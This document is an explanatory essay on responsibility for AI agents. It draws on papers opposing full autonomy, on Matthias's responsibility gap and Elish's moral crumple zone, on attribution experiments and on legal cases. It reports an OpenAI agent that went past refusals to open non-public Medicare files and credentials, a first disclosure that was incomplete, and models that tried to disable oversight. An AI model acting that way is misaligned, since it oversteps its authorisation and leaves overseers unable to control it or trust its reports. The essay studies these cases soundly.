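Some researchers think that no amount of testing would justify the highest level of autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected claims about the benefits and harms of agents from research, product marketing, surveys and news reports, and sorted them by the values at stake, such as safety, privacy and trust. They found that some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy, while others grow as people give up control. Safety worries them most, partly because one failure can lead to others. For example, an outsider who hijacks an agent and obtains confidential information can use it to harm the user's finances or to choose further victims.

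"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, which could allow it to override human control. The paper favors semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar conclusion but define fully autonomous AI differently, as AI that develops its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They offer 12 arguments against it, including threats to human survival, inherited bias, attacks by outsiders, blind trust and cases in which models tried to disable oversight. The risk that an AI will change its own goals is a good reason to keep someone able to stop it. Job losses are a weaker reason, because a closely supervised system can replace workers too. They also cite a count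 of press-reported AI incidents that stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose above 600 after early 2023. But many more people began using AI in that period, so the count can't show whether each use became riskier or whether autonomy caused the rise.

By either definition, a joinery firm's system that pays invoices on its own isn't fully autonomous, because the owner sets its goal and it works with fixed tools. A programming agent that runs its own code could come closer to what Mitchell and her co-authors oppose, even if it often asks for approval. Anyone citing these works for or against a particular product should therefore check which definition that product meets.

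One objection to keeping people involved is that they slow the work down and sometimes make it worse. Feng and colleagues accept that full autonomy might make sense when the information is too complex for a user to follow, or when the agent works in a closed environment that contains its mistakes. Adewumi and colleagues answer that treating people as a bottleneck leaves them without a meaningful role. That is a reason to value human involvement, but it doesn't show that involvement reduces errors, which has to be measured for each task.

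Others reply that developers can make AI friendly or ethical enough to need no oversight. Adewumi and colleagues respond that current training methods don't achieve this reliably. They cite research in which making a model more helpful partly conflicted with making it harmless. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra supports them, since the model became better at finishing tasks and worse at staying within its limits.

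Human oversight becomes less reliable when people hand over all the routine work, because they lose the practice they need to judge difficult cases. After a year without checking an invoice, the joinery's owner may no longer recognise a false one. To help people keep their skills, Tomašev and colleagues suggest leaving some tasks to them even when the AI could do the work more cheaply.

The two papers disagree less in practice than their titles suggest. Adewumi and colleagues decline to prescribe one form of oversight for every use, and Mitchell and colleagues accept agents that leave some control with people. Under both positions, the owner need not approve a £50 invoice by hand, but she must be able to see what the system is doing, change its limits and stop it before a loss becomes permanent.

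## Assigning responsibility for what a system does

If the joinery's system pays the timber merchant twice, someone has to explain what happened, prevent a repeat, and either recover the £3,200 or bear the loss. Who should do this depends partly on whether a person decided to make the payment.

An adviser's mistake usually does no harm until someone relies on it, and that person may catch it first, though a persuasive adviser makes this less likely. When a system acts, this check exists only if someone has built it in. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) describes the same change in health care, where a network of agents "acts, not merely informs", and quotes a prediction that such systems might order diagnostic tests or adjust doses by themselves. A doctor who receives a suggested dose can check it against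 the patient's record before the patient takes it. If an agent changes the dose directly, the patient may be the first person to notice a mistake. When several agents work in sequence, it is also harder to tell whose mistake it was.

### One wrong payment, with an adviser and with an agent

Suppose the joinery has grown, and a bookkeeper now gives the system its weekly instruction while the owner approves payments. The system fails to notice that both timber invoices have the same order number. The account holds £9,000, and paying all four invoices would take £7,460 and leave £1,540, so the duplicate doesn't cause a shortfall that would reveal it.

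An adviser would list all four invoices, and the bookkeeper would pay them through the bank's website. An agent with an approval step would send the owner four requests, and she would click "approve" on each. An agent without one would pay all four, and nobody would look until the bank statement arrived. The loss is the same each time, but the people involved owed different things:

- The developer, which built the system, owed the joinery adequate testing and an honest account of known weaknesses, such as missing duplicates. For an agent, it also owed working spending limits, a reliable log and a way to stop the system.
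- The deployer, which is the joinery as a firm, owed a sensible choice of system and sensible limits. A weekly limit of £4,500 would have stopped the agent before it paid all four invoices.
- The user, here the bookkeeper, owed a clear instruction and an up-to-date ledger. With the adviser, she also owed a check of the list, because she made the payments.
- The approver, here the owner, owed each request a proper look. If the screen showed only a supplier and an amount, however, she could not have seen that the order numbers matched. In that case, more of the fault lies with whoever designed the screen.

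If the joinery removes the approval step, the approver's duty ends and the joinery becomes more responsible as deployer. It decided in advance that these payments needed no approval, so it should be able to explain why, for example by citing a year of test results and a low spending limit.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some actions of learning machines, nobody can fairly take responsibility. His argument has roughly four steps:

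1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, which its makers did not write and cannot fully predict.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator therefore has enough control over everything the machine does.
4. Society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions.

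The second step describes language models well, since no programmer wrote the rule the joinery's model uses to compare invoices. The first and third steps are easier to dispute. A dog's owner can't predict everything the dog will do, but she can decide whether to let it off the lead near a road. Similarly, a firm that can't predict a particular wrong payment may still control whether the system has access to the bank and how much it can spend.

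Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, denied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that such technology creates a gap. He argued that responsibility takes several forms, and that people can demand an explanation or a change in behaviour even when nobody deserves blame in the fullest sense. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody is responsible in any way, but it is less convincing about blame. If the developer tested the system well, the joinery set tight limits, and a fault appeared that no expert would have expected, perhaps nobody deserves blame.

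The law can still decide who pays. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of accidents on whoever can prevent them most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same system, and a fault costs each of them an average of £30 a year. The developer could fix the fault for £5,000, or each firm could guard against it for £20, which comes to £20,000 in total. Under this approach, the developer would bear the cost of the fault.

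| Who bears the loss | What they do | Cost of prevention | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firms | Each spends £20 on its own check | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| The developer | Fixes the fault once | £5,000 | £30,000 |

Both remedies are worth their cost, but making the developer liable leads to the cheaper one. The answer would be different for a rule that allows payments only to known suppliers, because the joinery already has a list of its suppliers and the developer does not. This approach doesn't require proof that anyone acted badly, which helps when the facts about blame are unclear, but it does require a court to estimate what prevention would have cost each side.

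### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that when something goes wrong in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

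In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety practices, which the company had more influence over than she did. Elish's argument requires only that the operator takes more of the blame than her control justifies, even if she is partly at fault, as Vasquez was.

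At the joinery, the owner's click can play the same part. The log would show that she approved both timber payments, and the developer could point to it. To judge whether it is fair to blame her, an investigator can give several competent people the same requests, with the same screen and time for each, and count how many notice the duplicate. If only one in ten does, "human error" is a poor explanation, and the approval step was always a weak safeguard.

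The two problems can occur together. A company may claim that nobody could have predicted what its system did, while an approver several steps away takes the blame for failing to stop it.

### How people attribute harm to an AI

Judges and juries decide these questions partly by common sense, so it matters how ordinary people assign causality and blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied this in five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a short story in which an AI, a person or both had a part in hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the harm, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the harm would have been without that party. Ratings for different parties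 did not have to add up to 100.

In the first experiment, 50 participants judged a case in which a user asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking. On average, they rated the AI 80 for causality and the user 42. For blame, the averages were 78 and 45. The effect sizes, calculated as the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences, were 0.78 for causality and 0.66 for blame. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

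The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people, although the group sizes they report add up to 162.

| What the AI decided | Causality: AI | Causality: user | Effect size | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user ordered the hacking | 62 | 82 | 0.52 | 47 | 87 | 0.96 |
| The means: the user asked only for money | 80 | 51 | 0.69 | 74 | 50 | 0.48 |
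| The goal and the means | 78 | 48 | 0.58 | 73 | 49 | 0.44 |

Participants' judgments changed when the AI chose the method. Letting it choose the goal as well did not significantly change how much they thought it caused the outcome. They still gave the user who had only asked for money a blame rating of about 50, so they did not fully excuse the user because of the AI's decision.

In the third experiment, with 160 recruits, the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. When the AI asked only for money and the person chose to hack, participants rated the person's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 25, with an effect size of 1.80. A human who made the same innocent request of an AI received twice as much blame as this AI. People therefore seem to expect more care from a person who gives an AI a task than from an AI that gives a person a task.

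The fourth experiment, also with 160 participants, added the developer. In one version, the developer had learned from its tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests, and the user had asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised. Participants judged the developer about equally causal in both versions. Including the developer lowered the user's ratings, especially in the second version, but hardly changed the AI's. These results count against the idea that an autonomous AI makes people overlook the company that developed it.

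In the last experiment, with another 160 participants, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78 for causality and the model 69. The user's rating fell to 25, from 51 when the story presented the AI as a single system. A defendant could exploit this by describing its product as a long chain of models, harnesses and tools. Investigators should decide what counts as the system before asking who was responsible.

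All five experiments used the same kind of crime, and participants gave opinions about a story rather than a verdict after hearing evidence. No one in the stories approved the AI's actions, so the experiments do not test Elish's theory. A useful next experiment would include someone who clicked "approve" without enough information.

### Responsibility in current law

#### Wrong advice from a chatbot

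The system only gave advice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. A chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, who needed to travel after his grandmother died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on his ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused the refund.

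Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and rejected the idea. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

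The airline was therefore liable even though a human decision came between the advice and the loss. Moffatt was a customer who could reasonably rely on what the airline told him. The joinery's bookkeeper differs because she works for the deployer, and checking invoices is her job. The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard for a company to argue against, since the company chose to put the chatbot on its website.

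#### Contracts that an agent makes

US contract law covered automated systems long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises contracts that electronic agents make, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

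Suppose an American joinery's agent is meant to order 10 sheets of oak at $80 each but orders 100. The bill is $8,000 instead of $800, and the joinery can't cancel the order just by showing that nobody approved it. The model law lets an individual avoid the effect of a typing error made in a transaction with someone else's electronic agent if the agent offered no chance to correct it, but this exception doesn't cover a mistake by the joinery's own agent. The joinery might still rely on the general law of mistake if the supplier knew that the order was wrong.

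These rules treat the program as a tool, in the everyday sense, of the person who uses it. They make clear who must pay the supplier, but not whether the joinery can recover the $7,200 from the developer. That depends on the contract between them, which may limit the developer's liability to a small sum.

#### An agent in a customer's account

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is a dispute about whose permission an agent needs. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser called Comet with an agent that can shop for the user. Amazon sued in November 2025, claiming that the agent entered customers' Amazon accounts without Amazon's authorisation and hid that it was automated. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

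In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that Amazon was likely to win its case. She treated the customer's permission and Amazon's permission as separate, and the agent had only the customer's. An appeals court soon suspended the injunction while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

The distinction matters even if Perplexity eventually wins. An account holder can let an agent use her account, but she can't waive the rules of a bank or shop. Before connecting an agent to an outside service, a deployer should therefore check that the account holder has agreed and that the service allows agents. If it checks only for the account holder's agreement, a typical early sign of trouble is that the service starts blocking the agent.

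#### California's rule on the autonomy defence

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the most direct way of using Matthias's argument to escape liability.

It does not make every defendant liable. A developer can still argue that its system did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen the loss, or that someone else was at fault. If the joinery were in California and sued the developer over the duplicate payment, the developer could not argue that "the model decided on its own", but it could argue that the joinery had connected the wrong ledger. The argument about foreseeability also remains available, and it is the stronger part of Matthias's case.

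#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 defines AI systems broadly enough to include both those that advise and those that act. The definition covers systems "with varying levels of autonomy" that produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions, and the Act has no separate category for agents. A person's duties depend mainly on their role and on what the system is for.

The Act lists choosing between job applicants as a high-risk use, but not paying suppliers. If a joinery in France used its invoice agent to shortlist apprentices, it would change the system's purpose and could take on the duties of a provider, the Act's word for a developer. The provider of a high-risk system must make human oversight possible and take account of people's tendency to rely too much on a machine. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's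 logs for at least six months. These rules would give an approver some protection from being blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, because an employer could not give the job to someone untrained. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so they do not apply yet.

Developers of general-purpose models already have duties under the Act, and developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. An agent built on such a model benefits from this work even if its own use is not high-risk. The Act mostly leaves compensation to other laws, including the EU's new product liability directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

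### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model about spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, and the model went beyond the public data when it had difficulty finding the answer. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met clear refusals and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

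OpenAI had developed the model, was running it and had set the task, so the difficulty of dividing responsibility among many firms hardly arises. No published account mentions anyone approving the model's actions, and no operator was nearby to take the blame. The case is a good test of Matthias's argument, because OpenAI did not intend or predict what the model did. But A News reports that the company later added network restrictions and monitoring. It could have added at least some of these before June, so it had more control than the model's unpredictability suggests.

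#### Three months before the government knew

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released on 23 November. The dates are in Australian time.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
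| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, which runs the portal, then the country's cyber intelligence agency and one minister's office |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing old training and evaluation runs. It had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, so it may have known for more than 29 days before it told the government. It then emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Services Australia rated the incident low-impact, and the prime minister's office heard about it only on 19 September.

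The first notice also seems to have been incomplete. OpenAI wrote in it that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords or keys that open a system, but A News reports that the company said in its fuller account at the end of September that the model had accessed them. The government had to correct its own account too. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles first described the agent's contact with three other public bodies as "entirely normal". OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had used government websites in ways "they were not authorised to", and its account included activity at those three bodies.

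OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking the facts is reasonable, but it need not delay a short warning. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the response "was not good enough" and that it is better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it.

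This dependence on the company is perhaps the most important feature of the case. Services Australia had not noticed the incident, so it could not ask for an explanation. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records. Monitoring the agents during the original runs would also have cost money, but it might have stopped some of these incidents before they affected anyone outside the company.

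#### Consequences so far

OpenAI apologised, and the press, at least, does not expect it to face a penalty in Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law, which the government has not confirmed. Marles had said in September that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. In November Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked about it, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

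Intent is one likely difficulty. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access applies only to a person who intends to get access and knows that it is unauthorised. If no one at OpenAI intended the access, and the agent is not a person in law, a criminal court may have nobody to convict. This gap is narrower than the one Matthias described because OpenAI can still explain itself, apologise and change its practices, as Tigard would point out.

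On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but it has not published the full report. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes several of them. One is that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time. Another suggests legal protection for companies that report, which would reduce their reason to stay silent while they investigate. A third raises the option of a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

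Such an offence would avoid the problem of intent, because a prosecutor would need to show what the company had failed to do instead of what someone there had wanted. Britain already uses a similar offence against companies that fail to prevent bribery. But much would depend on what counts as a reasonable step and on whether a minor intrusion involving no personal data counts as harm. Albanese did not say whether the June incident would have broken the proposed law.

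The government also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts that fines can be large enough to matter to such wealthy companies and wants their leaders to be criminally liable. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the bill should reach parliament in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome a duty to report and acknowledged that reporting is voluntary for now.

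### Whether an agent should have legal duties of its own

A more radical way to close the gap is to place the duty on the agent. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws, at least where the stakes are high, as in government, and to be loyal to their principals only within the law. They also propose that the law impose duties directly on agents, without necessarily giving them the rights of a person.

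Their main worry is an agent that carries out any order. Suppose the joinery's owner tells its bookkeeper to put a false date on an invoice to reduce the firm's tax bill. The bookkeeper may refuse because she could be punished or thinks it is wrong. A perfectly obedient agent would enter the false date. A dishonest official with thousands of such agents would need far fewer willing human accomplices. Penalties for the official come after the harm, if at all, whereas an agent that refuses can prevent it.

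The older idea of turning laws into computer code was practical only for precise rules, such as a speed limit. O'Keefe and his co-authors think language models make a broader approach possible, because they can read ordinary legal texts and reason about them. An agent will still encounter laws that are vague or that conflict between countries. Developers would have to test whether it refuses whenever a lawyer could raise a doubt, which would make it of little use, and whether it acts whenever it finds an argument in its favour, in which case the duty to obey the law would prevent little.

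The opposing view is that only people and firms can bear duties. An AI agent has no money to pay a fine, and a prison sentence would not punish it. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that making AI systems legal persons could let the people behind them escape liability. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot shows how attractive that escape would be. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggested in 2024 that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and hold the people and companies who use them to standards of reasonable care.

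O'Keefe and his co-authors can answer part of this objection. A duty on an agent need not replace a duty on its developer, and developers can train an agent to follow a rule without any threat of punishment. Legal duties would also provide a standard for judging the agent's actions. In the Medicare case, an investigator could ask whether a person who knowingly did the same things would have broken the law. If so, OpenAI would have to explain why its agent did them, even though no employee intended it to.

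But the law can get most of this benefit by placing the duty on firms. It could require developers to build agents that refuse clearly illegal actions, and treat an agent's illegal act as evidence that the developer or deployer took too little care. That seems the safer choice for now, because it keeps liability with someone who has money and the power to change the system. The case for duties on agents themselves would grow stronger if agents began to operate with no identifiable owner, since there would be no firm to hold responsible.

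### Duties by role

The table combines duties that the law already imposes in some places with others that these cases suggest. In a small firm, one person may hold several of the roles.

| Role | With an adviser | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the accuracy of the advice, publish known weaknesses and correct serious faults | Also test whether the agent stays within its authorised scope and refuses clearly illegal orders; provide limits, logs and a way to stop it; monitor internal runs and promptly warn outsiders whom it has affected |
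| Deployer | Choose a system that suits the task, keep its information correct and answer to customers who reasonably rely on it | Also set spending limits and permissions, check that outside services allow the agent, keep the logs, give approvers enough time and information, and compensate outsiders for losses where the law requires it |
| User | Supply accurate facts and check the advice in proportion to what is at stake | Give a clear and lawful goal, stay within her own authority and report anything unusual |
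| Approver | Usually the same person as the user, who decides whether to follow the advice | Check what the request shows, and refuse it if the information or the time is insufficient |
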